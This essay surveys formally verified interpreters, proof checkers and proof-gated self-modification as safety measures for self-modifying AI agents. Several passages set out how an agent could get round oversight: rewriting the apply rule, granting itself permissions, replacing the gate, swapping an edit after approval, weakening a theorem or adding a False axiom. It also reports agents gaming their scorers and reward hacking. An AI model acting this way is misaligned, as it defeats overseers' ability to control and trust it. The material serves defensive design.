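# Formally verified lambda-calculus kernels as a safety guarantee for self-modifying AI agents

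## Lambda calculus, kernels and machine-checked proof

A self-modifying agent is an AI system that can change its own code, tools, instructions or weights while it is in use. Testing such a system before release establishes little, because a different version may be running a week later. One safety proposal runs the agent on a small interpreter built on the lambda calculus, a notation for functions from the 1930s, and allows changes to the most sensitive operations only when they come with a machine-checked proof. This is meant to guarantee that a property stated in advance, such as "the agent never writes outside its own folder", survives every change, whoever or whatever suggested it. The guarantee holds only if the interpreter, the proof checker and the wording of the property are all sound, and it does not cover how well the agent does its job.

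*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) divides self-modification into a substrate (the system open to change), a gate that accepts or rejects each change, and a proposer that supplies the change and evidence for it. The proposer can be a person, a language model or a search program. Only the gate has to be trusted, so it should be small and mechanical. Ramana Kumar's project at Cambridge, described in the Future of Life Institute's *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, started from a similar requirement that an agent should modify itself only if it can at least trust the modified agent to take only safe actions.

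### What a self-modifying agent can change

Six parts of an agent are open to change, at least in principle:

- **Instructions**, the text that the language model reads before and during a task, along with any memory it keeps between tasks.
- **Tools**, the programs that the agent can call. It can write new ones or revise old ones.
- **Harness code**, the program around the language model that carries out its requests and returns the results.
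- **Weights**, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts.
- **The evaluator**, the interpreter that gives all the agent's code its meaning.
- **The checker**, the program that accepts or rejects proofs about changes.

Agents that alter the first four already exist. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) sorts them by whether the model, the context, the tools or the architecture changes, and *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) uses a similar division into assets, architecture and model. *Evo²* (2026) changes the harness and the weights together. The agent's edits to its own harness, and the results of running them, become training data for the weights, and the updated model guides the next round of edits. A guarantee about the harness alone would not cover the changes to the weights.

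Neither survey has a heading for the evaluator or the checker, which are the proposal's main concerns. Explaining why requires some lambda calculus.

### Functions and substitution

Wadler, in *Propositions as Types*, calls the lambda calculus remarkably compact, and it is. It contains variables, functions and the application of functions, and nothing else. A variable is a name such as x. The expression λx. M is a function that takes an input, names it x and returns M. The expression M N applies the function M to the input N. Computation consists of one rule, beta-reduction:

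(λx. M) N → M[x := N]

The right-hand side means "M, with N in place of every x that belonged to this λ". So (λx. x) y reduces to y.

One rule goes a surprisingly long way. Alonzo Church, who invented the calculus, represented the number n as a function that takes f and x and applies f to x n times. One is then λf. λx. f x, and two is λf. λx. f (f x). The function λn. λf. λx. f (n f x) adds one to a number, since it applies f once more than n does. Here it is at work on the number one, with the variables of "one" renamed g and y to keep them apart:

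```
(λn. λf. λx. f (n f x)) (λg. λy. g y)
→ λf. λx. f ((λg. λy. g y) f x)      one replaces n
→ λf. λx. f ((λy. f y) x)            f replaces g
→ λf. λx. f (f x)                    x replaces y
```

The last line is two, and no further reduction applies to it. Three substitutions have computed 1 + 1.

The renaming was optional in this example, but sometimes correctness depends on it. The term (λx. λy. x) y should reduce to a function that ignores its input and returns the outer y. Substituting without renaming gives λy. y, which returns its input instead. A correct implementation first renames the inner variable to z and gets λz. y.

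### Eval and apply

An interpreter for this language needs only two procedures, which call each other. Berkeley CS61AS's *Lesson 11 Intro* describes both. One evaluates a combination by evaluating its parts and applying the operator to the operands. The other applies a procedure by evaluating its body in an environment that links its parameters to the arguments. The following version handles functions of one argument and is written in the style of the programming language Scheme.

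```
(define (eval exp env)
  (cond ((variable? exp) (lookup exp env))
        ((lambda? exp)   (make-closure (param exp) (body exp) env))
        (else            (apply (eval (operator exp) env)
                                (eval (operand exp) env)))))

(define (apply fun arg)
  (eval (closure-body fun)
        (extend (closure-env fun) (closure-param fun) arg)))
```

The environment, `env`, is a table of variables and their values. A closure is a function stored with the environment in which it was created. To call a function, `apply` records the argument as the parameter's value, and `eval` looks up that value when it reaches the variable, so the function's body doesn't have to be rewritten.

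Suppose that a stands for 1 and b for 2, and consider ((λx. λy. x) a) b. The operator of this application is itself an application, (λx. λy. x) a, so eval handles that first. Apply records x = 1 and evaluates the body, λy. x, which produces a closure that stores x = 1. Eval then evaluates b to 2, apply adds y = 2 to the closure's table, and the body x evaluates to 1.

Every function call in every program the interpreter runs passes through apply. McCarthy (1960), which introduced Lisp, gave apply the theoretical role of a universal Turing machine, a single machine that can run any program, and the practical role of an interpreter. The University of Washington's *Eval and Apply; Meta-circular Interpreters* says the evaluator "determines the meaning of expressions in a language".

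Whoever controls apply can therefore change what an agent does without changing its code. For example, an agent's code might call a function named may-send? before each email, with a correct proof that the code sends nothing unless may-send? returns true. If someone adds a line to apply that returns true whenever the function is may-send?, the agent will send emails that the original function would have blocked, even though the agent's own code is unchanged and the proof still checks. Function application is thus a critical operation, because altering it could void the guarantee, and Amin's gated reflective tower, a stack of interpreters in which the rule for application is itself replaceable data, puts a gate in front of this rule.

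A short interpreter can still be wrong. McCarthy (1959), in *Recursive Functions of Symbolic Expressions and Their Computation by Machine*, had to attach an erratum to his definition of eval. One error was typographical and the other was conceptual. The conceptual error was that the program replaced symbols inside quoted text, which it should have left alone, whenever they shared a name with a variable of the lambda expression.

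### Two programs called "kernel"

The interpreter kernel is the small program that runs the agent's code by evaluating expressions and applying functions. Logicians also use the word "kernel" for a proof checker, the small trusted program that accepts or rejects a finished proof. The manual of Lean, a programming language and proof assistant (a program for writing and checking formal proofs), describes a minimal kernel that only checks proof terms. If the proof checker is faulty, the gate can admit a change on the strength of a false theorem. Even with a correct checker, a fault in the interpreter kernel means that the running agent departs from the code that the proof describes.

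Both programs can rest on a lambda calculus, though usually not on the same one. In the untyped calculus a function can take itself as input, and (λx. x x) (λx. x x) reduces to itself forever. A related problem made Church's first system, which he intended as a logic, inconsistent. He fixed it by assigning types to terms, which ruled out self-application and guaranteed that every computation halts. Wadler describes the two uses of the calculus, as a logic and as a general programming language, as in a sense mutually exclusive, because a language that can express every computation must contain programs that never halt, while the consistency of Church's typed logic depends on every term halting. *Strongly-normalising agents*, Bak's draft formalism for self-modifying agents, applies the same restriction to the agent by writing it in a typed calculus without general recursion. Type checking then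 always finishes, but there are some programs the agent can no longer express.

### How a typed term can be a proof

A type records what sort of value a term has. The notation x:A means that x has type A, and A → B is the type of functions that take an A and return a B. Two rules govern functions:

1. If M has type B on the assumption that x has type A, then λx:A. M has type A → B.
2. If M has type A → B and N has type A, then M N has type B.

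A and B can also be read as statements, and the arrow as "implies". The first rule then means that if B follows from the assumption A, then A implies B. The second means that B follows from "A implies B" and A. Both are ordinary rules of logic. Haskell Curry noticed the match in 1934, and in a 1969 manuscript William Howard extended it to the other logical connectives and to "for all" and "there exists". On this reading, a statement is a type, and a proof of it is a term of that type.

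The statement A → (A → B) → B means that if A holds, then B holds whenever A implies B. The term λx:A. λf:A→B. f x is a proof of it.

| Term | Type | Logical reading |
|---|---|---|
| x | A | Assume A |
| f | A → B | Assume that A implies B |
| f x | B | So B |
| λf:A→B. f x | (A → B) → B | B follows if A implies B, still assuming A |
| λx:A. λf:A→B. f x | A → (A → B) → B | The whole statement, with no assumptions left |

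A proof checker uses the same table. If someone submitted λx:A. λf:A→B. x, the checker would compute the type A → (A → B) → A, find that it differs from the statement, and reject the term. The manual of Rocq, another proof assistant, describes its kernel as a type checker that verifies that terms have their expected types. Types that include "for all" can express statements about programs, such as "for every state the agent can be in, the following holds".

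### Checking a proof and finding one

The checker has a rule to apply to each piece of a term, but someone looking for a proof has infinitely many candidate terms to search, perhaps with no solution among them. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a university lecture, illustrates this with Peirce's law, ((P → Q) → P) → P, which is a well-formed type that no term of the basic typed calculus has.

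Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *microLean and macroLean*, timed Lean on three small theorems, and it checked each in 1.2 to 2.6 milliseconds. Finding proofs takes longer, though machines now do much of it. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), which concerns proofs about the compiled code of xv6, a small operating system, any edit to the source changed the whole compiled program and disturbed the proofs. After each edit an AI agent repaired them all within several hours. (These are much larger proofs than the three theorems, so the times do not give a ratio.)

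Proof checking can be slow. A checker may have to evaluate parts of a term to see whether two types agree, so even a short proof can require a long computation. *Keel* (2026), a verified checker inside the Linux operating system, avoids this problem by construction, finishing in time proportional to the size of its input and using a bounded amount of memory.

Because checking a proof is separate from finding it, the proposer need not be trusted. As Adam Chlipala argues in a passage reproduced in *What is the kernel?*, a reader who wants to believe a proof can ignore any bugs in the search and rely on the small checker that examines the result. Proof-carrying code, in which the supplier of a program also supplies the proof, builds on this separation.

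Small checkers go back to LCF, a proof-checking program that Robin Milner developed at Stanford in 1972. It stored whole proofs, which filled the memory, so Milner kept only the theorems in its successor, Edinburgh LCF. Gordon explains in *From LCF to HOL* that theorems form a protected data type whose starting values are axioms and whose only operations are rules of inference, so a program can obtain a theorem only by proving it. However elaborate the surrounding code, "all values of type thm must be theorems" (Edinburgh LCF's 1979 preface, quoted in Paulson's 2012 *LCF + Logical Frameworks = Isabelle*).

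Lean and Rocq instead follow the de Bruijn criterion. They produce the complete proof as a term, which an independent program can check again. Amin treats both designs as one discipline that pairs untrusted search with a small trusted checker. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, insists that they are alternatives, because an LCF system leaves no certificate for a sceptic to examine. Paulson's distinction seems more useful for a gate that receives proofs from unknown sources, because the agent's operator will probably want to keep the evidence for each change and recheck it later with a different checker.

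The simplified checker of Wang and colleagues takes about 100 lines of code. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* puts Lean's full kernel at a couple of thousand lines, while van Doorn (2025) guessed 20,000, with 6,000 to 8,000 for independent checkers that can handle Lean's main mathematical library. Van Doorn warned that he might be wrong, but his figures for working checkers make the estimate of a couple of thousand hard to believe.

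Lean's kernel is not infallible either. In July 2026 its developers fixed two faults within a week, each of which could make the kernel accept a proof of False, from which every other statement follows. Lean (2026) credits one discovery to Patrick Hulin, who had help from the language model GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other to Ramana Kumar.

### What the checker takes on trust

A checker can confirm that a proof meets its specification, the formal statement of what is to be proved, but not that the specification matches what people meant. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* gives the example of someone who sets out to prove that every prime above 2 is odd, but writes a theorem about a prime p with the extra hypothesis p = 4. No such prime exists, so the theorem is vacuously true and Lean accepts it. Paulson regards wrong definitions as the most important worry that remains after a full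 check, and a greater one for real-world systems than for mathematics, where the definitions usually already exist.

The checker, the hardware and the software that runs the verified program also have to work. Together with the specification, they make up the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold but hasn't been proved. The trusted base can be larger than it looks. For example, *who watches the watchers* describes a 156-byte ZIP file that could trigger a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the support code beneath every compiled Lean program. No proof about a program written in Lean would have caught this overflow.

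### From one step to every reachable state

A guarantee for a self-modifying agent has to cover states that nobody has seen yet. The standard tool is an invariant, a property that holds at the start and that every permitted step preserves. Let Init(s) mean that the agent can start in state s, and let Step(s, t) mean that it can move from s to t in one step. The state includes everything that can vary, the agent's code among it, so rewriting a tool is a step like any other. To establish an invariant P, one proves two things:

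1. If Init(s), then P(s).
2. If P(s) and Step(s, t), then P(t).

P then holds in every reachable state. The proof is by induction on the number of steps. A state reachable in zero steps is a starting state, so P holds in it by (1). Suppose P holds in every state reachable in n steps, and let t be a state reachable in n + 1 steps. The last step led to t from some state s reachable in n steps. P holds in s by supposition, so it holds in t by (2). A gate enforces (2) for self-modifications by rejecting any change that comes without a proof that it preserves P.

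The property people care about is often too weak to satisfy (2) on its own. Let P be "the agent has never sent an email". P may hold in every reachable state because the agent never receives permission to send. But (2) covers every state where P holds, including one where the agent has sent nothing but already has permission to send. The next step from that state could break P. The remedy is to prove the stronger property that the agent has never sent an email and has no permission to send one.

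The condition that the gate imposes on each change must also protect the system over a series of changes. Amin distinguishes the policy, which each change must meet, from the guarantee, which emerges across all of them. In her main example the policy is conservative extension, which means that a change must keep every result the old system produced and may add results only where the old system failed. If the second version keeps all the results of the first, and the third keeps all those of the second, then the third keeps all those of the first. A policy that let each change alter one per cent of results would not give this guarantee, since a hundred permitted changes could leave nothing of the original behaviour.

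The induction proves a safety property, which means that nothing forbidden ever happens. Any violation would occur at a definite step, so a step-by-step argument can rule it out. A safety property does not show that the agent performs well, since an agent that sits idle forever also never sends a forbidden email. The harness-rewriting methods that *Evo²* builds on test each edit on tasks and keep the useful ones, which provides evidence of performance but does not prove that any behavior is impossible. The Gödel machine, a theoretical agent, rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite serves its goals, and that is far harder to prove than safety.

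A gate can refuse every change that lacks a valid proof, including harmless ones, so it does not have to decide whether each possible change is safe. This answers an old objection based on undecidability. Church showed that no program can decide, for every lambda term, whether its computation halts, and the same difficulty prevents any program from correctly sorting all possible changes into safe and unsafe. *Keel* also accepts mistaken rejections, which reduce precision but never safety.

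A harder problem for the induction is that Step must keep describing the real machine. If the agent can rewrite apply, it may then be able to make moves that the proof does not cover. The proof must then either treat apply as part of the state and cover every permitted version of it, or rely on something beneath apply that the agent cannot change.

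## Deciding which parts of the agent must stay fixed

Before proving anything, the designer has to decide which operations are critical and who may change each one. "Fixed" here means that the agent can't change a part. Someone else must still be able to, because a scorer or specification can be wrong from the start and need repair.

### What an agent could gain by changing each part

An agent that can edit `apply` can override its own checks, as the `may-send?` example showed. If the gate runs on the same interpreter, the edit can also change how the gate behaves, even if the gate's file is read-only. A part of the agent therefore stays fixed only if everything it runs on is fixed too.

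An agent could gain more directly by changing its own permission grants. An agent that may read mail but not send it could add sending to its grant and leave its code alone. It could then send mail without violating the theorem "the agent sends nothing without permission." Grants therefore have to come from someone else. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent runtime of the same name, written in Lean, and proves that no agent grants itself permissions.

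With the gate, one bad change is enough. Once an agent has replaced it with a program that always accepts, every later change gets through, including changes to apply and to the grants. (A gate or checker could also change under proof, but that takes extra machinery, and without it both belong among the fixed parts.)

The scorer is the program that measures how well each version of the agent does its job. The system usually uses these scores to choose which versions to keep, so an agent that can corrupt the scorer to raise its own score can preserve a useless version of itself without breaking a safety proof. In systems that use no proofs, the score may be the only check on new versions.

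If the specification changes, every proof stays valid but proves a different statement. This is the hardest kind of tampering to notice because the checker still reports success.

Changing the log benefits an agent only later, when people try to work out what happened or restore an earlier version and the entry they need is missing or false. The agent's actions must still add entries to the log, so a program outside the agent should write them, and nobody should change them afterwards.

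### Does anything have to stay fixed?

*Deconstructing Superintelligence* (Perrier, 2026) argues that some part of a self-modifying system must stay fixed, because modification is always the action of one part on another, and the part doing the modifying has to stay as it is "at least for the duration of change". The paper is about identity, meaning what makes a heavily modified system still the same system, but its argument also bears on safety.

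The formal version treats the states of a system as vectors. An operator U updates the state, and an operator D stands for the tests by which the system tells its own features apart. The commutator [U, D] = UD − DU is zero when the order of updating and testing makes no difference. Now let R be the system's description of itself, and suppose that R combines D only with operators that commute with U. Perrier proves that

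[U, R] = Σⱼ Aⱼ [U, D] Bⱼ

for some operators Aⱼ and Bⱼ. If R is D², for example, the sum is [U, D]D + D[U, D]. An update that disturbs the tests therefore disturbs the self-description as well, unless the terms happen to cancel or vanish. For a gate, the worry is that a change which reaches the tests can also alter the verdict on itself.

An agent can keep some part of itself fixed during every change without having a permanent kernel. If one half rewrites the other on Monday and is itself rewritten by that other half on Tuesday, nothing of the original need remain by Wednesday. The case for keeping one part fixed throughout is more practical. A safety proof needs premises that later changes cannot falsify, and the easiest way to get them is to prevent the agent from modifying some part of itself.

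Perrier's condition for a lasting identity is also stricter than safety requires. Let U be the update and Π the operator that picks out the safe states. Perrier requires UΠ = ΠU, which means that the update keeps safe states safe and unsafe states unsafe. An invariant requires only that safe states stay safe, or UΠ = ΠUΠ. An update that repairs an unsafe state therefore fails Perrier's condition, even though the repair does no harm.

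One rule still holds, which is that neither a change nor its proposer may affect the gate or the files under examination while the gate is judging the change. Otherwise an agent could submit a harmless edit, wait for approval and swap in a different one before installation. The gate can prevent this by making its own copy of the edit, judging it and installing that same copy.

A type checker needs such protection too. No edit changes the rules of Lean's logic, but the program that applies them is a file, and an agent with write access to it can replace it. *Loom in Lean* (lispmeister, 2026), a proposal for an agent that gradually rewrites itself in Lean, instead describes the checker as "the rules of the language itself" and so not a file that anyone could overwrite. The proposal does acknowledge a similar gap in the agent's memory store, where anything that writes to the store directly bypasses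 the typed layer in front of it. Its author dropped the memory plan a day later in favour of an existing product, so the design was never tested.

### Where recent systems draw the line

Perrier cites an older observation that anyone who builds a Gödel machine must either accept an endless series of evaluators, each judging the one below, or declare one of them fixed. Builders of self-improving agents have mostly declared one fixed.

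In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe their coding agent of that name, which rewrites its own Python code but not the language model it runs on. They considered it impossible in practice to prove that most changes are beneficial, so they tested each new version on programming tasks instead. Over 80 iterations, the agent's success rate rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agent could not alter the procedure that kept the archive of versions and chose which to modify next. According to Ganesan (2026), in *Infinity Machine*, the project documented reward hacking of its own tests, which is a reason to expect interference wherever an agent can tamper with its checks.

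In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated the fixed parts of the system from the changeable ones more strictly. Their agent proves theorems in Lean and may rewrite its prompts, its tools, its proof workflow and the procedure that proposes further rewrites. A fixed runtime handles verification and scoring. It rechecks each proof with a trusted copy of Lean instead of relying on the agent's report of success. The agent's code runs in separate processes on a copy of the workspace, and the runtime reverts or rejects any change it detects to its own files.

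The agent began with a single attempt at each proof and no means of repairing a failed one. Fifteen generations later, the best version solved 45.1% of 244 problems that had played no part in selection. The path there was uneven:

| Generation | Solve rate on held-out problems | Difficulty of the training problems (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.7% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 38.9% | 1.11 |
| 9 | 11.9% | 2.07 |
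| 13 | 40.6% | 3.17 |
| 15 | 45.1% | 3.17 |

The training problems got harder, according to fixed rules, as the agents mastered them. In a comparison run with unchanging problems, the top two agents solved 32.0% and 26.6% of the held-out set. Each result comes from a single run, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

The agent in the generation 9 row was the best of its generation on the training problems, but it did slightly worse than the original agent on the held-out ones. The fixed verifier ensured that each counted proof was valid, but it could not ensure that successive versions improved. The boundary also caused failures. One version built an index of known lemmas that needed to start a separate program, which the runtime forbids, and the resulting error crashed nearly every task.

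Li and colleagues contrast their design, which keeps the evaluator fixed, with the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which the evaluators evolve along with the agents. That system is meant for tasks that may have no settled right answer. Proof checking does have a right answer, so there is little reason to let the criterion change.

The Infinity Machine is a research agent that searches for solutions to open problems and can edit itself. Ganesan divides it into an editable "genome", which holds the prompts, tools, skills and accumulated advice, and a "kernel", which holds the scorers, the gate, the version history and the budget. This kernel is neither an interpreter nor a proof checker. Anything that would let the agent change its own grade goes in the kernel. The gate rejects any edit that changes even one byte of a kernel file or touches more than 12 files. It then runs the edited agent on two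 sets of tasks, and rejects the edit if either score falls by more than 0.03 or the cost exceeds 1.5 times the old cost. A human reviews any gain above 0.3, which is considered suspiciously large.

Further safety rules limit what the agents can reach while they work:

- Each agent runs in a fresh sandbox, an isolated environment whose system files are read-only and whose network connection is off by default.
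- Kernel code, scorers, hidden test data and passwords never enter the sandbox.
- The kernel scores each solution in a different sandbox and keeps its own record of what the agent ran.
- A spending cap stops an agent at its next call to the language model.
- Agents cannot publish anything.

These rules have had little testing. The gate evaluated only one change that the system had derived itself, a set of four pieces of advice drawn from earlier runs. The advice raised the score on one set of tasks from 0.927 to 0.944 and left the score on the other at 1.000, but it roughly doubled the cost, from $2.72 to $5.50, so the gate rejected it. The cost limit worked, but the rule protecting kernel files went untested because no edit violated it. Ganesan saw no attempt to escape a sandbox or read hidden data, but did not search the records systematically for one.

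The scorers held up less well. Agents exploited them four times without altering them. On one task, which asked for the smallest neural network that could add ten-digit numbers, an agent cut its parameter count from five to one by rewriting four parameters as constants in the program. On another, a search for planets in telescope data, an agent noticed that the scorer set no limit on credit for single dips in brightness and submitted 240 of them. Ganesan had to tighten the scorers by hand. Keeping a scorer out of the agent's reach prevents tampering but doesn't correct loose scoring rules, so a fixed part needs an owner who can change it.

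### Weakening the theorem instead of breaking it

In a project where the proofs sit beside the code, an edit that breaks a proved property does not build, as Eisenach and colleagues point out. That sounds like a complete defence, but it assumes that the theorem itself stays the same. Suppose an agent's code comes with this theorem in Lean, which states that any path the agent can write to lies inside its home folder:

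```
theorem stays_home (s : State) (p : Path) :
    canWrite s p → inside home p
```

If the agent changes its file tool to accept any path, the proof fails and the build stops. But suppose the tool accepts any path only in debug mode, and the same edit adds a condition to the theorem:

```
theorem stays_home (s : State) (p : Path)
    (h : s.debug = false) :
    canWrite s p → inside home p
```

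The new statement is true, its proof checks and the project builds, but the agent can now switch on debug mode and write anywhere. This is specification tampering. The agent can also do it without editing the theorem's text, by redefining `inside` so that it holds for every path. The theorem then no longer restricts where the agent can write.

Theorem-proving systems already guard against this, since a model under pressure to produce a proof can succeed by proving an easier statement. The harness in *daVinci-Prover* (2026) counts a proof only if its declaration and its elaborated type, the statement after Lean has filled in everything left implicit, match the original. That check would catch the added condition. It would not by itself catch an altered definition of `inside`, because the type would still contain the same name, but the harness also keeps the Lean project used for verification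 in a read-only directory. Li and colleagues' runtime instead supplies the theorem's statement, takes only the body of the proof from the agent, and rejects any body that contains top-level commands, which could introduce a substitute theorem. For C programs, *Towards Agentic Proof Harness Engineering* (2026) lets the agent read the original project but write only in a separate verification folder.

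The permitted axioms need the same protection. Lean accepts axioms without proof, so an agent that may add one can add False and derive any theorem it wants without changing the specification. Li and colleagues' runtime rejects `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. A less obvious case is `native_decide`, which runs compiled code and trusts the answer, adding Lean's compiler to the trusted base. None of the runtime's stated rules forbids it, and Li and colleagues' later agents kept it as a quick first attempt. That may be acceptable for competition problems, but when a proof gates critical operations, someone other than the proposer should decide whether to trust the compiler, because the proposer benefits from every shortcut.

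The specification and the list of axioms therefore need an owner separate from whoever proposes changes. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) makes a similar division for proofs. Its harness is the trust anchor, and every candidate must pass through it to reach the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq). But the harness can only enforce the statement it is given, so someone has to make sure that statement is correct. *AIProver* (2026) translates written mathematics into Lean. Lean certifies that the result is type-correct, and a separate judge checks that the formal theorem neither adds assumptions nor drops conditions.

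Separate ownership doesn't prevent honest mistakes. In one of the Infinity Machine's autonomous runs, an agent wrote the scoring rule for a task about sorting with as few comparisons as possible, but reversed the scale, so a record-breaking answer would have scored 0.364 and the existing record 0.455. The kernel's calibration tests, an auditing agent that tried 23 exploits and an independent checker all missed the error. Ganesan, a human with no stake in an easy score, made the same mistake on a chip-design task but noticed it before any agent ran.

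An owner does not have to approve every change to the specification. The gate could let the agent strengthen it, given a proof that the old version allows every state the new one allows, with both versions using the old definitions. After any number of such changes, the specification would still imply the original property. The current state must also satisfy the new version, or the agent could "strengthen" the specification into one that no state can satisfy. If the agent later needs a looser specification, for example to write to a shared folder, the owner has to decide, because no proof can show that the looser version is what people want.

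## Requiring a proof with every change

Once the specification has an owner, the gate must check each change against it without trusting the proposer. Operating systems have the same problem when an application supplies a small program to run in the system's core, where one stray write can crash the machine. Necula and Lee (1996) proposed in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* that each such program come with a proof of its own safety, and called the combination proof-carrying code.

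### How proof-carrying code works

The receiver of the program and its supplier divide the work as follows:

1. The receiver publishes a safety policy. It consists of a procedure that turns any program into a logical formula, the rules that proofs may use, and a precondition, which states what the receiver guarantees when the program starts.
2. The supplier runs the procedure on the program. If the resulting formula, the proof obligation, is true, the program cannot violate the policy.
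3. The supplier proves the formula and attaches the proof to the program.
4. The receiver runs the procedure again on the program that arrived, and checks that the attached proof is a proof of that formula. If it is, the program runs without further checks.

The repetition in step 4 protects against tampering. Because the receiver computes the obligation from the code, a proof for an earlier version or of an easier statement will not match. If someone alters the code and the proof still fits, the altered code is safe too.

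The procedure works backwards from the condition that must hold when the program ends. An instruction that reads memory adds the condition that the address is readable, and one that writes to memory adds that the address is writable. A branch produces one condition for each outcome. Necula and Lee wrote the proofs in an extension of the typed lambda calculus, so checking a proof meant checking its type. Their checker was about five pages of C code.

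They tried the method on packet filters, short programs that examine each incoming network packet and decide whether an application should receive it. The policy let a filter read only the packet and a small scratch area, write only to the scratch area, and jump only forwards, which ensures that it stops.

| Packets accepted | Instructions | Size with proof (bytes) | Checking time (milliseconds) |
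|---|---|---|---|
| All internet (IP) packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. With a theorem prover that Necula and Lee called a toy, finding a proof took 5 to 10 seconds, thousands of times longer than checking it.

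The filters then ran about ten times as fast as those of the Berkeley Packet Filter, an interpreter that checks memory accesses as they happen, and about 25% faster than filters with safety checks inserted into the machine code. Compared with the Berkeley Packet Filter, the TCP filter made up for its proof-checking time after 1,200 packets, or about one second of traffic on the measured network. Compared with the filters with inserted checks, it took 28,000 packets, or about half a minute.

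Packet filters are an easy case because they contain no loops. A loop needs its own invariant, and Necula and Lee had to write one by hand for a 39-instruction checksum routine. They also warned that proofs can grow exponentially with the size of the program, although theirs did not.

### A spending limit

Suppose that an agent may spend at most L in total, and that b records what it has spent so far. The specification is the invariant b ≤ L. The following routine receives the cost c of a purchase and returns the new total:

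```
(define (spend b c L)
  (if (<= c (- L b))
      (+ b c)
      b))
```

If the purchase does not fit, the agent does not pay and the total stays the same. Working backwards, the result must be at most L. On the paying branch the result is b + c and the test has succeeded, so the obligation is:

b ≤ L and c ≤ L − b imply b + c ≤ L

Adding b to both sides of the second inequality proves it. On the other branch the obligation is just that b ≤ L implies b ≤ L. In Lean, the paying branch looks like this:

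```
theorem spend_ok (b c L : Nat)
    (h₁ : b ≤ L) (h₂ : c ≤ L - b) : b + c ≤ L := by
  omega
```

The `omega` procedure finds arithmetic proofs automatically, and Lean's kernel checks them. The hypothesis h₁ is needed because Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so L − b is 0 when b exceeds L. Without h₁, the values b = 12, c = 0 and L = 10 would be a counterexample.

Now suppose the agent proposes a shorter version that drops the test and always returns b + c. The agent must then prove that b ≤ L implies b + c ≤ L. The implication fails at L = 10, b = 8, c = 5, where the new total is 13. A false statement has no proof in a sound system, so the gate rejects the change whatever the agent submits as a proof.

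The rules must also describe the arithmetic of the machine that runs the code. Necula and Lee's rules use 64-bit arithmetic, in which a sum that reaches 2⁶⁴ wraps around to a small number. Suppose the routine tested b + c ≤ L instead. With L = 10, b = 8 and c = 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wraps around to 7 and the purchase passes. The original test compares c with L − b, which is 2, so the purchase fails.

That wrapped total of 7 satisfies b ≤ L, and so does the total from a routine that always returns 0. If the invariant were the whole specification, the gate would admit either routine, and the agent could then spend without limit. The specification should also require that the new total equal the true sum of b and c whenever the agent pays.

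### Code that rewrites itself while running

Necula and Lee's receiver checks a program only once, so the program must not change afterward. Their packet-filter policy ensures this by letting a filter write only to its scratch area, which prevents it from overwriting its own instructions. Programs that overwrite their own instructions need a different kind of proof.

Cai, Shao and Vaynberg developed a method for verifying self-modifying code in 2007. Earlier methods assumed that a program's code never changed, but theirs treats instructions as ordinary data in memory. For a jump to address 100, for example, the proof has to establish which instruction is stored there at that moment and that it is safe to run. They used separation logic, in which a proof about one region of memory can ignore the rest, so overwriting one piece of code does not invalidate proofs about the others. They proved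 the method sound in Coq and applied it to realistic examples, which run on ordinary x86 hardware or a simulator.

Others have extended this work. *Verified Abstract Interpretation Techniques for Disassembling Low-level Self-modifying Code* describes an analyser that extracts memory-safety properties automatically and has been proved correct in Coq. The analyser ran on several of the 2007 examples. In *Verified Just-In-Time Compiler on x86*, Myreen verified a compiler that produces machine code while a program runs. The proof includes a model of the processor's instruction cache, because a processor may keep using its cached copy of an instruction after the program overwrites the original.

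Progress has been slow, though. In *Smocq*, a student project, Buzzetti (2026) verified a toy program that changes parts of its own instructions, but offered only a sketch for a realistic hot patcher, which replaces code in a running program. For an agent, it seems wiser to forbid programs from rewriting themselves while running and to send each new version through the gate as a whole, so that the proof covers code that doesn't change until the next approved version.

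### Rice's theorem and the changes a gate refuses

Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given property, unless every computable function has the property or none does. The spending example shows why. For any program M, we can write a spending routine that runs M and then overspends if M finishes. This routine is safe exactly when M runs forever. An algorithm that could decide whether any spending routine is safe would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

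A gate avoids this problem by rejecting any change that lacks a valid proof, but it also rejects some harmless changes. For some M that run forever, the gate's logic cannot prove that they do. (If it always could, an algorithm could solve the halting problem by running M while searching through all possible proofs.) The spending routine built from such an M is harmless, but it can never pass the gate.

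Few people will want to run that routine. Most refusals will probably involve ordinary code whose safety depends on something outside the code being checked. The version of `spend` without a test is harmless if every caller checks the cost first, but its own proof obligation is still false. The proposer can make c ≤ L − b a precondition and prove it at each call, or put the test back. Necula and Lee recommended extra run-time checks of this kind for programs that are hard to prove safe, though they slow the program somewhat. Many refused changes could be accepted this way.

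The rejection of safe code is a practical problem in Linux. Its eBPF system, which grew out of packet filters, now runs large extensions for storage, networking and scheduling. The standard verifier analyses each extension before it runs, and *Rex* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) identifies some safe extensions that it rejects. The verifier has to work out the safety argument without the programmer's help. With proof-carrying code, a programmer who knows why an extension is safe could supply that argument.

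### Does general intelligence rule out certified safety?

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, claims that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system that has stopped changing its behaviour, and that such a system is no longer general. If so, a gate that requires a proof with every change could guarantee lasting safety only for agents that have little need for it, because their behaviour no longer changes.

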